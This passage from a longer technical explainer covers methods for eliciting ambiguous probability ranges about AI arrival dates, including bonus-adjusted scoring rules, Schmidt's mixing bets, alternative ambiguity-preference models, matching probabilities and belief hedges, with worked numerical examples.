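If a researcher knows that an expert has maxmin preferences, a small change to the quadratic rule is enough to find the expert's interval. Under the ordinary rule, the expert reports a probability near 50% because the worst case depends on the report. Adding a bonus can fix the worst case at one end of the interval.

Suppose the researcher halves all the chances of winning and adds a 50-percentage-point bonus if the milestone does *not* arrive. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an expert with a point credence should still report it honestly. But non-arrival is now the better outcome whatever the expert reports, so the worst case is always b, the highest probability of arrival in the expert's range, and a maxmin expert reports b. If the bonus is for arrival instead, the expert reports a.

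| Panel | Reports with a bonus for no arrival | Reports with a bonus for arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | all 40% | all 40% |
| Split | half 10%, half 70% | half 10%, half 70% |
| Unsure | all 70% | all 10% |

This separates all three panels, but it could also produce false signs of a range. The students who reported 50% to even out their chances had exact probabilities. With a bonus for no arrival, people like them might report a higher number to make up for the smaller chance of winning if the milestone arrives. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to ask the same people about an urn with known contents. Experts who gave the worst case only part of the weight would cause the opposite error, since their two reports would be closer together than the true ends of the interval.

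A personal stake can act like a bonus. A maxmin expert whose AI shares would become very valuable on arrival might report the lower end of the interval under the ordinary rule, because the worst case for the expert's total wealth is the lowest probability of arrival.

The expert must also treat the two questions separately. If the researcher pays for one of them at random and the expert treats them as a single gamble, the bonuses cancel out, and the expert again answers both with the point in the interval nearest to 50%.

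## How a mixing bet works

In a mixing bet, the forecaster divides lottery tickets between an event happening and not happening, then repeats this at different odds. The researcher infers the belief interval from these choices, so the forecaster doesn't have to report a probability or a range. One reason to use bets is that people may act on a range of probabilities they can't or won't state. Schmidt published the method in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2025, six years after the first working paper.

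The idea goes back to the statistician Cedric Smith, who suggested in 1961 that a person's beliefs could be defined by the odds at which they would agree to bet. An expert who would bet for or against arrival only at very good odds would refuse both bets at the odds in between. But people also refuse bets because they distrust whoever is offering them or don't want the trouble. In Schmidt's version, every ticket has to go on one side or the other, so a cautious forecaster splits the tickets instead of refusing.

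### The tickets and the odds

A number q between 0 and 1 sets the odds. If the forecaster puts a share x of the tickets on the event and the remaining 1 − x on its complement, the chance of winning a fixed prize is

xq if the event happens, and (1 − x)(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The researcher then draws a random number to decide whether the forecaster wins. The payment is again binarised, so risk aversion over money doesn't affect the forecaster's choice.

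Suppose q is 0.7 and the forecaster has 100 tickets. Each ticket on the event adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of winning if the event happens, and each ticket against it adds 0.3 points if it doesn't.

| Tickets on the event | Tickets against | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 60 | 40 | 42% | 12% |
| 30 | 70 | 21% | 21% |
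| 0 | 100 | 0% | 30% |

With 30 tickets on the event and 70 against, the chance of winning is the same whether or not the event happens. This is a full hedge, and one exists at any odds. If x = 1 − q, the chance of winning is q(1 − q) in both cases.

The *break-even probability* is the probability at which a ticket on the event is worth as much as a ticket against it. If the event has probability p, the two tickets are worth pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which are equal when p = 1 − q. At q = 0.7, the break-even probability is 30%.

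The researcher repeats the task with several values of q, then picks one at random and pays only for that one. This is meant to make the forecaster treat each bet as if it were the only one. The derivations below assume that the forecaster does so and thinks the random numbers are unrelated to the event.

### What a forecaster with a point credence does

For a forecaster with a point credence p, the overall chance of winning is

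p × xq + (1 − p)(1 − x)(1 − q) = (1 − p)(1 − q) + x[p − (1 − q)]

The share x appears only in the last term, so the chance of winning changes linearly with x. If p is above the break-even probability 1 − q, the bracket is positive and the forecaster should put every ticket on the event. If p is below 1 − q, the bracket is negative and the forecaster should put every ticket against it. If p equals 1 − q, the bracket is zero and all splits are equally good.

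This produces the single switch described earlier. If the researcher raises the break-even probability in steps, the point credence lies between the last value before the switch and the first value after it.

Schmidt gave another explanation of why the forecaster sets x to 0 or 1 in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (2019). Think of x as a forecast of a number that will be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with a perfect forecast, the forecaster loses q(1 − x) if the number is 1 and (1 − q)x if it is 0. With these penalties, the best forecast is a quantile, such as the median when q is one half. Because the number can only be 0 or 1, its quantile is also 0 or 1, except when there is a tie.

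### What a maxmin forecaster does

Now suppose the forecaster has the belief interval [a, b] and judges each split by its worst case. The formula for the chance of winning is the same, but it helps to collect the terms that contain p:

(1 − x)(1 − q) + p[x − (1 − q)]

If x is larger than 1 − q, the forecaster does better when the event happens, so the worst case is the lowest probability, a. If x is smaller than 1 − q, the forecaster does better when it doesn't happen, and the worst case is b. This gives two formulas for the worst-case chance of winning:

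- When x is at least 1 − q, it is (1 − a)(1 − q) + x[a − (1 − q)].
- When x is at most 1 − q, it is (1 − b)(1 − q) + x[b − (1 − q)].

Suppose the break-even probability lies strictly between a and b. The bracket in the first formula is then negative, so a forecaster with more than 1 − q of the tickets on the event should move some off it. The bracket in the second formula is positive, so a forecaster with less than 1 − q on the event should move some onto it. The best choice is therefore x = 1 − q, the full hedge, which fixes the chance of winning at q(1 − q).

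If the break-even probability, 1 − q, is below a, both brackets are positive and the forecaster should put every ticket on the event. If it is above b, both are negative and every ticket should go against. The forecaster is indifferent only when 1 − q is at an end of the interval. If it equals a, putting any share of the tickets from 1 − q to 1 on the event gives the same worst case. If it equals b, the same is true of any share from 0 to 1 − q.

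The *mixing interval* is the range of break-even probabilities at which a person splits the tickets. For a maxmin forecaster, it equals the belief interval. *Mixing intensity*, the smaller of x/(1 − q) and (1 − x)/q, measures how close a split comes to the full hedge. It is 0 if all the tickets are on one side and 1 at the full hedge. At q = 0.7, putting 30 of the 100 tickets on the event has an intensity of 1, and putting 15 on it has an intensity of 0.5. Maxmin forecasters who mix should have an intensity of 1, although people with other kinds of ambiguity aversion may have a lower intensity.

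For a maxmin forecaster, one of three choices is always optimal: betting everything on the event, betting everything against it, or hedging fully. A researcher could therefore offer only these three options, which are easier to explain than a free choice of x. At q = 0.7, the options are a 70% chance of the prize if the event happens, a 30% chance if it doesn't, and a 21% chance either way.

### Human-level AI by the end of 2030

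Two hypothetical forecasters consider the event "human-level AI by the end of 2030". One has a point credence of 0.35. The other has the belief interval [0.15, 0.55], centered on the same value, and follows maxmin. The researcher offers them nine mixing bets, with break-even probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how each forecaster values the options, expressed as chances of winning.

| Break-even probability | Full hedge | Point credence 0.35: all on / all against | Choice | Interval [0.15, 0.55]: worst case all on / all against | Choice |
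|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.315 / 0.065 | on | 0.135 / 0.045 | on |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.280 / 0.130 | on | 0.120 / 0.090 | mix |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.245 / 0.195 | on | 0.105 / 0.135 | mix |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.210 / 0.260 | against | 0.090 / 0.180 | mix |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.175 / 0.325 | against | 0.075 / 0.225 | mix |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.140 / 0.390 | against | 0.060 / 0.270 | against |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.105 / 0.455 | against | 0.045 / 0.315 | against |
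| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.070 / 0.520 | against | 0.030 / 0.360 | against |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.035 / 0.585 | against | 0.015 / 0.405 | against |

The first forecaster switches between 0.3 and 0.4 and never mixes. The second mixes at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

At a break-even probability of 0.3, q is 0.7. If the second forecaster bets everything on arrival, the worst case is a 15% probability of arrival, so the chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. If the forecaster bets everything against arrival, the worst case is a 55% probability of arrival, so the chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. Mixing guarantees a 0.21 chance of winning. The first forecaster could also get 0.21 by mixing, but thinks that betting on arrival has a 0.245 chance of winning, so mixing would give up 3.5 percentage points with no benefit.

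A split can be better than both of the bets it combines because their worst cases can't both be true. The worst case for the bet on arrival is a 15% chance of arrival, and the worst case for the bet against arrival is a 55% chance. The split puts 30% of the tickets on arrival and 70% against. Averaging the two worst-case values with those weights gives only 0.3 × 0.105 + 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.126. In general, the full hedge is worth q(1 − q)(b − a) more than this average. Here the difference is 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. For a point credence, b − a is zero and the advantage disappears.

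The incentive to mix is weakest near the ends of the interval. At 0.5, the second forecaster gains only 2.5 percentage points by hedging instead of betting everything against arrival, compared with 7.5 points at 0.3. The forecaster therefore loses less by answering carelessly at 0.5, so the measured ends of an interval are likely to be less reliable than its middle.

### What the grid can miss

A researcher who measured the second forecaster's interval from the lowest to the highest break-even probability at which the forecaster mixed would get 0.2 to 0.5, a length of 0.3, when the true length is 0.4. The forecaster bet everything on arrival at 0.1 and everything against it at 0.6, so the interval can't extend below 0.1 or above 0.6. Its true length must therefore be between 0.3 and 0.5.

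Each end of the interval can lie almost one step beyond the last bet on which the forecaster mixes, so with steps of 0.1 the measured length is too short by less than 0.2, as Schmidt notes. Someone with the interval [0.11, 0.59] would make the same nine choices as our forecaster, and the measured length would be 0.18 too short. With steps of 0.05, the error would be less than 0.1, but the forecaster would have to make 19 choices instead of nine.

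The nine odds can be too far apart to measure a short interval. Someone with the interval [0.32, 0.38] would not mix at any of them, and so would give the same answers as the forecaster with a point credence of 0.35. Someone with [0.31, 0.49] would mix only at 0.4, so the measured length would be zero.

### Why one split isn't enough

Mixing at two different break-even probabilities is evidence that a forecaster holds a range. Mixing at only one doesn't show this, because a forecaster with a point credence might also mix there. Every expert on the agreed panel has a point credence of 40%, so at a break-even probability of 0.4 they are all indifferent and might all split their tickets. An expert with a point credence would split at 0.3 only if that credence were exactly 30%, so no such expert would split at both.

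The test resembles the pair of choices that separated the three panels earlier. Preferring the full hedge to both pure bets at a break-even probability of 0.4 is like preferring a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of winning to a bet on arrival, and a ticket with a 60% chance to a bet against it. The two chances in the earlier test added up to less than 100%, which ruled out every point credence. Here they add up to 100%, so someone with a point credence of exactly 0.4 would be indifferent between the hedge and the bets, and might still mix. Mixing at a second set of odds as well rules out that credence.

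Schmidt proves that, for the ambiguity-averse forecasters the theory covers, beliefs are ambiguous if and only if the person prefers to mix at two or more odds. The "only if" part assumes that the researcher can try any odds. Every interval longer than a point contains more than one break-even probability, but a particular grid may miss them. Mixing at two odds is therefore better evidence for a range than failing to do so is for a point credence. Researchers could make ties less common by using break-even probabilities such as 0.37, which few people would have as a point credence.

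They also have to look at each person's choices separately. At a break-even probability of 0.5, every expert on the unsure panel, with the interval [10%, 70%], puts half of their tickets on arrival. On the split panel, the 50 experts at 70% put all their tickets on arrival and the 50 at 10% put all theirs against it. Both panels put half of their tickets on arrival in total, although nobody on the split panel mixes.

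### From one date to a timeline

A researcher can study a whole timeline by offering mixing bets on arrival by each of several dates. The bets on each date bound the forecaster's probability of arrival by that date, and together these bounds form a band that contains every timeline distribution the forecaster considers possible. Schmidt describes this method for any uncertain number, such as a year of arrival.

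The choice of dates matters because a forecaster can have a range for one date and a point credence for another. The expert described earlier thinks everything depends on one project, which is due to finish in 2039 and has a 10% to 70% chance of success. This expert has a point credence of zero for arrival by the end of 2038 and would never mix for that date, but would mix for most of the odds on the grid for 2040. Schmidt shows that if a forecaster's beliefs about the year are ambiguous, mixing bets on at least one date could reveal the ambiguity, but the researcher has to include that date or one close enough to it.

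If a forecaster has a single timeline distribution, the researcher can trace it as precisely as they like by adding dates and odds. This doesn't work for a forecaster with several distributions, because the band can also contain curves that the forecaster rejects. For example, an expert whose probabilities for 2028 and 2040 rise and fall together would reject a curve that passes through the top of the 2028 interval and the bottom of the 2040 interval, even though it fits inside the band.

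### Why the impossibility results don't apply

Singh and colleagues give and summarise proofs that show how hard it is to pay people for reporting a range honestly. Mixing bets don't contradict these proofs, because the forecaster never reports a range for the researcher to score. Instead, the researcher assumes that the forecaster follows a particular decision rule and works out which interval would explain the forecaster's many choices.

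The proofs require an honest report to do at least as well as any other at every probability in the forecaster's range, and mixing doesn't meet that standard. For the forecaster with the interval [0.15, 0.55], the full hedge has a 21% chance of winning at a break-even probability of 0.3. If the true probability of arrival were 55%, betting on arrival would have a 38.5% chance of winning. If it were 15%, betting against arrival would have a 25.5% chance. At every probability in the interval except 30%, one or the other of these pure bets beats the hedge. The forecaster still prefers the hedge because maxmin ranks bets by their worst cases.

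Mixing bets also don't reward people for pretending to know nothing, which was the problem with paying for the report "0% to 100%". A forecaster could imitate complete ignorance by hedging fully in all nine bets, but would then have only about an 18% chance of winning, since the researcher pays for one bet at random. The forecaster with a point credence of 0.35 expects a 37.5% chance from betting on their actual beliefs, so pretending would roughly halve their chance. But hedging is the best choice for a maxmin forecaster who holds the interval [0, 1], because every pure bet has a worst-case chance of winning of zero.

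The researcher needs many choices because a single scoring rule reveals only one point of the interval. Scoring rules usually have an "equalizer", a report that earns the same score whether or not the event happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that a maxmin forecaster reports the equalizer if it lies inside their interval, and otherwise reports the nearest point of the interval. The equalizer of the quadratic rule is 50%, and Schervish and colleagues construct another rule whose equalizer is about 57.7%. A maxmin forecaster with the interval [15%, 55%] would report 50% under the quadratic rule and 55% under the other, while a forecaster with a point credence of 35% would report 35% under both.

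So a researcher could learn about the interval by changing the scoring rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for general decision models* (Chambers, 2008), a maxmin forecaster always reports a probability from their own set, and for every probability in the set, some rule leads them to report it. The two bonuses in the previous section worked this way, by moving the equalizer to 0% or 100%.

Mixing bets change the odds instead of the scoring rule, but the two methods are closely related. Suppose the researcher picks the odds at random from all those possible, and the forecaster treats all the bets as one gamble. The forecaster bets everything on the event at break-even probabilities below some number r and everything against it above r. Schmidt shows that the chance of winning is then

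½[1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens, and ½(1 − r²) if it doesn't.

These are half the chances under the binarised quadratic rule for a report of r. In effect, the quadratic rule combines a mixing bet at every possible set of odds into one gamble, and the forecaster chooses only where to switch. The forecaster with the interval [0.15, 0.55] would switch at 0.5, which guarantees a 37.5% chance of winning. To see the full interval, the researcher needs the forecaster to consider the bets one at a time.

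The researcher also needs to be right about which decision rule the person follows. Schervish and colleagues discuss a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, under which an option is acceptable if it is the best at some probability in the person's range. When the break-even probability lies inside that range, every way of allocating the tickets is acceptable, because all of them are equally good at that probability. A person who follows Levi's rule might therefore split the tickets at all odds whose break-even probability is in their range, or at none of them.

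## When the mixing interval differs from the belief interval

A maxmin forecaster mixes at exactly the break-even probabilities inside the belief interval. Economists have proposed several less extreme rules for choosing under ambiguity, and under most of them the forecaster mixes over a shorter range. How much shorter depends on how strongly the forecaster dislikes ambiguity and, for some rules, on the size of the prize.

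### Probabilities that count for less

A forecaster with *variational preferences* still looks for the worst case, but takes some probabilities less seriously than others. Each probability p has a cost c(p), and the value of a bet l is

U(l) = min over p in [a, b] of (E_p[u(l)] + c(p))

The penalty is zero for the probability the forecaster finds most plausible and rises for probabilities further away. A less plausible probability therefore determines the value of a bet only if it lowers the bet's expected utility by more than its penalty. If the penalty is zero throughout the interval, the rule is the same as maxmin.

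Schmidt shows that when the break-even probability 1 − q lies inside the belief interval, the forecaster should put this share of the tickets on the event:

x = 1 − q − c′(1 − q)/u

Here c′ is the slope of the cost, and u is the utility of the prize compared with winning nothing. If the formula gives more than 1, the forecaster puts every ticket on the event, and if it gives less than 0, the forecaster puts every ticket against it. Outside the belief interval, the forecaster always bets everything on one side.

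Suppose the belief interval is [0.15, 0.55] and the cost is c(p) = 5(p − 0.35)², which has slope 10(p − 0.35). If u is 1, the formula becomes x = 3.5 − 9(1 − q), which lies between 0 and 1 only for break-even probabilities from about 0.28 to 0.39. If u is 10, x is 0.35 at every break-even probability in the belief interval, so the forecaster mixes throughout the interval.

| Utility of the prize | Mixes from | Mixes up to | Length |
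|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The stakes matter because the penalty stays the same when the prize grows. A probability of 0.15 has a penalty of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which equals 20 percentage points of winning chance if winning is worth 1, but only 2 points if it is worth 10. In this example, the mixing interval matches the whole belief interval once the prize is worth about 3.6.

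Binarised payment doesn't solve this problem, because the size of the utility gap between winning and losing still matters. Widening that gap can also be expensive. If utility is the square root of money, a prize with ten times the utility costs a hundred times as much.

With break-even probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the forecaster with the small prize would mix only at 0.3. Someone with a point credence of exactly 30% might do the same, so the researcher would have no firm evidence that the forecaster's belief interval is 40 points wide. Offering only three options (everything on the event, everything against it, or the full hedge) makes the problem worse, because this forecaster would choose the full hedge only between about 0.32 and 0.37, a range that contains none of the nine break-even probabilities. A maxmin forecaster would lose nothing from the restriction.

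The size of each split gives the researcher extra information. With the large prize, our forecaster puts 35 of 100 tickets on the event at all odds in the interval. The full hedge would be 20 tickets at a break-even probability of 0.2 and 50 at 0.5. If two people have the same belief interval and utility, the one with proportionally lower costs is more averse to ambiguity and splits closer to the full hedge.

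A researcher could also repeat the bets with a larger prize. If the mixing interval grows, the bets with the smaller prize captured only part of the belief interval. Variational forecasters never mix outside their belief interval, so the longest mixing interval is the best estimate of it, though the belief interval may be longer still.

### A spread of probabilities and a dislike of spread

Another rule gives each possible probability a weight. An expert might think that the chance of arrival by 2040 is either 15% or 55%, and consider the two equally likely. A forecaster with *smooth second-order preferences* works out the expected utility of a bet at each probability, transforms it with a function φ, and only then takes the average:

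U(l) = E_P[φ(E_p[u(l)])]

P is the set of weights. If φ is a straight line, this forecaster behaves like someone with a point credence of 35%. If φ flattens as utility rises, the forecaster dislikes bets whose chance of winning varies a lot across the probabilities, much as a risk-averse person dislikes variation in money. The full hedge has the same chance of winning at every probability.

Schmidt proves that an ambiguity-averse forecaster of this kind mixes on an interval that contains the mean, which is 35% here. The interval's length is harder to interpret. The table uses φ(z) = −e^(−θz), where a higher θ means more aversion to ambiguity.

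| Possible probabilities | Aversion θ | Utility of the prize | Mixes from | Mixes up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or 55% | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 15% or 55% | 1 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 15% or 55% | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 25% or 45% | 9 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The forecasters in the last two rows would be very hard to tell apart, although one has a 40-point range of possible probabilities and mild aversion, while the other has a 20-point range and strong aversion.

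For this φ, multiplying the utility of the prize by ten has the same effect as multiplying θ by ten, so larger stakes reveal more of the range. If φ is the square root, however, a larger prize raises the value of every split in the same proportion, so the mixing interval doesn't change. Schmidt's result on large stakes assumes that aversion, measured by −φ″/φ′, never falls towards zero, but for the square root it falls towards zero as utility grows.

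Comparing one expert's mixing intervals for different events is safer than comparing intervals between experts. If an expert's attitude to ambiguity stays the same from one event to another, and they mix over a longer interval for 2040 than for 2030, they probably perceive more ambiguity about 2040. The same difference between two experts could come entirely from their attitudes to ambiguity.

### Why α-maxmin allows no clean separation

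Under *α-maxmin preferences*, the forecaster takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best case, with weight α on the worst. Maxmin is the special case in which α is 1, and anyone with α above one half is ambiguity-averse. In the online appendix to his paper, Schmidt shows that such a forecaster, with a set of probabilities [a, b], mixes from

αa + (1 − α)b to αb + (1 − α)a

An α-maxmin forecaster with the belief interval [0.15, 0.55] and α = 0.75 has the mixing interval [0.25, 0.45]. A maxmin forecaster with the belief interval [0.25, 0.45] would make the same choices in every mixing bet. A larger prize wouldn't distinguish them, because α-maxmin choices don't depend on the stakes. The sizes of their splits wouldn't distinguish them either, because both forecasters hedge fully whenever they mix.

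Other bets on the event have the same problem. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) gives the example of someone who values a bet on an event as much as a 66% chance of the prize, and a bet against it as much as a 26% chance. These values fit the range [0.5, 0.9] with α = 0.6, but they also fit [0.65, 0.75] with α = 0.9. Two values are not enough to determine both ends of the range and α.

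One solution is to measure α with an urn about which the forecaster knows nothing. If the forecaster treats every composition as possible, the set is [0, 1] and the mixing interval runs from 1 − α to α. The researcher can then correct the mixing interval for arrival, [a_m, b_m]:

a = [α(a_m + b_m) − b_m] / (2α − 1)

b = [α(a_m + b_m) − a_m] / (2α − 1)

With α = 0.75, this turns [0.25, 0.45] back into [0.15, 0.55]. But it assumes that the forecaster has the same attitude to ambiguity about urns as about AI, and considers every urn composition possible. If the forecaster ruled out the most lopsided urns and used the set [0.1, 0.9], the researcher would infer α = 0.7 and report [0.10, 0.60] for arrival. Errors become much larger as α approaches one half, because the formula divides by 2α − 1.

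Which rule people follow is partly an empirical question. In *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2014) designed a test with four types of prize-winning object, which they illustrate with an urn. Half of the balls are of types B1 and B2, and the other half are of types R1 and R2. Each half is divided separately, in unknown proportions. Suppose B1 and R1 could each make up 10% or 40% of all the balls. You can bet on B1, bet on R1, or flip a coin to choose between them.

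The coin gives you a 10% chance if both types are rare, 40% if both are common, and 25% if one is rare and the other common. An α-maxmin bettor considers only the extremes, 10% and 40%, which are the same for all three options, so the coin has no extra value to them. An ambiguity-averse bettor with smooth preferences likes the coin because it makes the 25% chance possible. Among people whose choices were sensitive to ambiguity, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for the class of rules that includes smooth preferences. The blending of beliefs with attitudes to ambiguity is therefore a practical concern for mixing bets.

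### People who hold a range and never mix

Someone who always bets by the midpoint of a range is ambiguity-neutral, and chooses exactly like a person with a point credence there.

Other people like ambiguity. At the extreme, a forecaster with *maxmax preferences* judges each option by its best case. At a break-even probability of 0.3, the forecaster with the range [0.15, 0.55] would value betting everything on arrival at 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385, betting everything against it at 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the full hedge at only 0.21. This forecaster never mixes and switches sides at a break-even probability of about 0.39. To a researcher, this would look like a point credence of 39%, so an absence of mixing can't prove that someone has a point credence.

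Schmidt's remedy for ambiguity seeking is the *separated mixing bet*, which splits each task into two choices. In one, the forecaster can put any share of the tickets on the event from 1 − q (the full hedge) to 1 (everything on the event). In the other, the share can be anything from 0 (everything against the event) to 1 − q. The table shows what three forecasters would do.

| Break-even probability | Point credence 0.35 | Maxmin, [0.15, 0.55] | Maxmax, [0.15, 0.55] |
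|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all on; hedge | all on; hedge | all on; hedge |
| 0.3 | all on; hedge | hedge; hedge | all on; all against |
| 0.5 | hedge; all against | hedge; hedge | all on; all against |
| 0.6 | hedge; all against | hedge; all against | hedge; all against |

Someone who hedges in both choices is ambiguity-averse, and someone who hedges in neither is ambiguity-seeking. In both cases the break-even probability lies inside the range. A maxmax forecaster does not hedge at any break-even probability in the belief interval.

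Separated bets require twice as many choices, 18 instead of nine on the grid used here. They also can't reveal the range of an ambiguity-neutral person.

### Asking about three periods

Most alternative methods start from *matching probabilities*. An event's matching probability is the known chance of a prize that a person finds as attractive as a bet on that event. For a maxmin forecaster with the interval [0.15, 0.55], the matching probabilities are 15% for arrival and 45% for no arrival, so a researcher could find the interval without any mixing.

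Matching probabilities have much the same weaknesses, though. Under α-maxmin they produce the same shortened interval as mixing bets. For the variational forecaster above, they give [0.30, 0.40] when the prize is worth 1 and [0.17, 0.53] when it is worth 10. They are simpler than mixing bets because the person compares a bet on the event with an ordinary lottery, while most splits in a mixing bet depend on both the event and a random draw.

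*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gets more information from matching probabilities by using three events, exactly one of which must happen. For AI timelines, these could be arrival before 2030, arrival from 2030 to 2040, and arrival later or never. The researcher measures six matching probabilities, one for each period and one for each pair of periods.

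Suppose a forecaster would bet according to the probabilities in the middle column if ambiguity did not affect their choices, but their matching probabilities are 0.6 times those figures plus 10 percentage points.

| The bet pays if AI arrives | Probability without ambiguity | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| before 2030 | 10% | 16% |
| from 2030 to 2040 | 30% | 28% |
| later or never | 60% | 46% |
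| by the end of 2040 | 40% | 34% |
| at any time except 2030 to 2040, or never | 70% | 52% |
| in 2030 or later, or never | 90% | 64% |

The researcher sees only the last column. But for anyone who is neutral to ambiguity, the matching probabilities of the single periods must average one third and those of the pairs two thirds, whatever the person believes about AI. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in a draft of the same paper, define two measures of how far someone departs from this:

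aversion = 1 − (average for pairs + average for single periods)

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (average for pairs − average for single periods)

Here the averages are 50% and 30%, so aversion is 0.2 and insensitivity is 0.4. Insensitivity means treating likely and unlikely events too much alike. It explains why this forecaster overvalues a bet on arrival before 2030 and undervalues a bet against it.

Two events aren't enough to measure insensitivity. On their own, matching probabilities of 16% for arrival before 2030 and 64% for its complement would also fit someone who thinks the chance of arrival before 2030 is 20% and multiplies every probability by 0.8.

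This matters for mixing bets on early dates. If the forecaster in the table follows α-maxmin, the mixing interval for arrival before 2030 runs from 0.16 to 0.36, which doesn't contain the 10%. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) reports that people commonly show strong ambiguity aversion for likely events and ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones. Schmidt's results don't cover attitudes that change direction in this way.

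*Belief hedges* also extends the method to more than three events. A belief hedge is a set of events chosen so that the person's unknown beliefs cancel out of both measures. One requirement is that every possible outcome appears in exactly half of the events. For example, a researcher could use six periods by asking for the matching probability of each period and of its complement.

The researcher needs a more specific model to turn these measures into a range. In one version of α-maxmin, every event has a range of the same length, equal to the insensitivity measure. The forecaster in the table would then have α = 0.75 and a range of 6% to 46% for arrival before 2030. But equal lengths are a poor assumption for timelines. The expert who thought everything depended on one project had a range of 60 points for 2040 and 0 points for 2038.

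Under smooth preferences, the aversion measure is roughly the variance of the possible probabilities multiplied by the person's aversion to that variance, so it again combines beliefs with attitude. Schmidt also objects that many questions concern only one event, such as whether a bank will fail, and that splitting it into three complicates the question unnecessarily. This objection is weaker for timelines, which divide naturally into periods.

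Baillon, Huang and their co-authors tested the measures by putting people under time pressure. The pressure increased people's insensitivity but not their aversion to ambiguity, which fits the idea that insensitivity reflects a poor understanding of the odds. A hurried expert could therefore appear to hold a wider range than a careful one with the same evidence.

Researchers should avoid periods in which arrival seems almost impossible. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, found that people overweighted very unlikely events, and did so more when the events stood alone than when they were part of larger ones. *Belief hedges* recommends using events with underlying probabilities between 5% and 95%.

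### Matching a range with a range

Some methods achieve a cleaner separation by assuming a single decision rule. Schmidt mentions two by the economists Bose and Daripa, one from 2022 for α-maxmin and one from 2023 that recovers the weights in smooth preferences. He also describes a 2023 method by Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang for quantities such as dates. It assumes the Hurwicz expected utility rule and produces one number for perceived ambiguity and another for aversion to it.

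Abdellaoui and colleagues object to methods that derive a person's range from underlying precise probabilities, because the assumption that people have such probabilities is least plausible where ranges matter most. Their method compares the event with an urn whose contents are only partly known. For example, an urn of 100 balls might hold at least 15 red and at least 45 blue, while the other 40 are red or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is then between 15% and 55%.

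The researcher looks for an urn that makes the forecaster indifferent between betting on arrival and betting on red, and also between betting against arrival and betting on blue. Under α-maxmin, the urn's range must then equal the forecaster's for any α except ½, because the same α applies to both sides of each comparison. When α = ½, only the midpoint of each range affects choices.

The search uses pairs of choices. If an ambiguity-averse forecaster sees an urn with a range of 25% to 45% for red and prefers the urn in both choices, the forecaster's own range must contain the urn's. If the same forecaster prefers the bets on AI both times, the urn's range must contain the forecaster's. A computer uses these choices to narrow down the forecaster's range, and the forecaster then checks the result and can correct it with two sliders.

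In one experiment, 101 people bet on the colour of a chip from a bag after seeing earlier draws from it. When half of those draws had been green, the median range implied by their bets was 64 points wide after 4 draws and 10 points wide after 100. Other participants stated a range for the same bags instead of betting, and their median width was 50 points after both 4 and 100 draws. Asking AI experts to state a range could therefore overstate ambiguity among those with the most evidence.

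Abdellaoui and colleagues also applied the method to a numerical quantity, the minimum temperature on an unknown winter day. They found a range for the probability that the temperature fell below each of several values. All the participants were in Paris, and for the median participant the ranges had an average width of 23 percentage points for Paris temperatures and 28 for Sydney temperatures. The same approach would work for the probability that AI arrives by each of several dates.

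The method still relies on people accepting the urn's stated range. If someone suspects that the 40 unknown balls are split fairly evenly, the urn is less ambiguous to them than the researcher thinks, and they will match their beliefs about AI to an urn whose stated range is too wide.

| Method | Events needed | Main assumption | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing bets | one | ambiguity aversion | the range under maxmin, often only part of it otherwise |
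| Separated mixing bets | one | consistent aversion or seeking | the same, including for ambiguity seekers |
| Matching probabilities | one | maxmin | the range |
| Belief hedges | at least three | few | aversion and insensitivity |
| Bose and Daripa | one | α-maxmin or smooth preferences | the range, or the weights within it |
| Bleichrodt and co-authors | a quantity, such as a date | Hurwicz expected utility | perceived ambiguity and aversion |
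| Matching intervals | one | α-maxmin, α not ½ | the range |

### Bets that a person can't rank

All of these methods assume that the forecaster can rank the options. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that people may also mix because they are indifferent between two bets or can't compare them. To detect these cases, they let participants bet on which of two shapes was larger or split the bet between the shapes. For each side of the bet, participants could give either a single matching probability or an interval.

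A maxmin bettor should give a single matching probability for each side, and the two should add up to no more than 100%. Someone who gives the interval 45% to 55% for both sides and splits the bet equally doesn't fit maxmin. Halevy and colleagues prove that this person doesn't fit a much broader class of rules either, in which people can rank every option and never dislike hedging. The choices in their experiment that violated expected utility almost never fit variational preferences or the other common models with several probabilities.

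An expert who can't rank the bets might still mix only at break-even probabilities inside the range, as under Levi's rule. But within the range, the expert could arbitrarily pick a side at some odds and mix at others, so the mixing interval could be much shorter than the range or have gaps.

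## What experiments on mixing have found

Schmidt tried mixing bets on 88 students at a laboratory in Frankfurt, with a prize of €10. The students bet on four events:

- drawing a blue ball from the laboratory version of Ellsberg's urn, which has a known chance of one third
- drawing a dotted ball from the same urn, which has a chance anywhere from zero to two thirds
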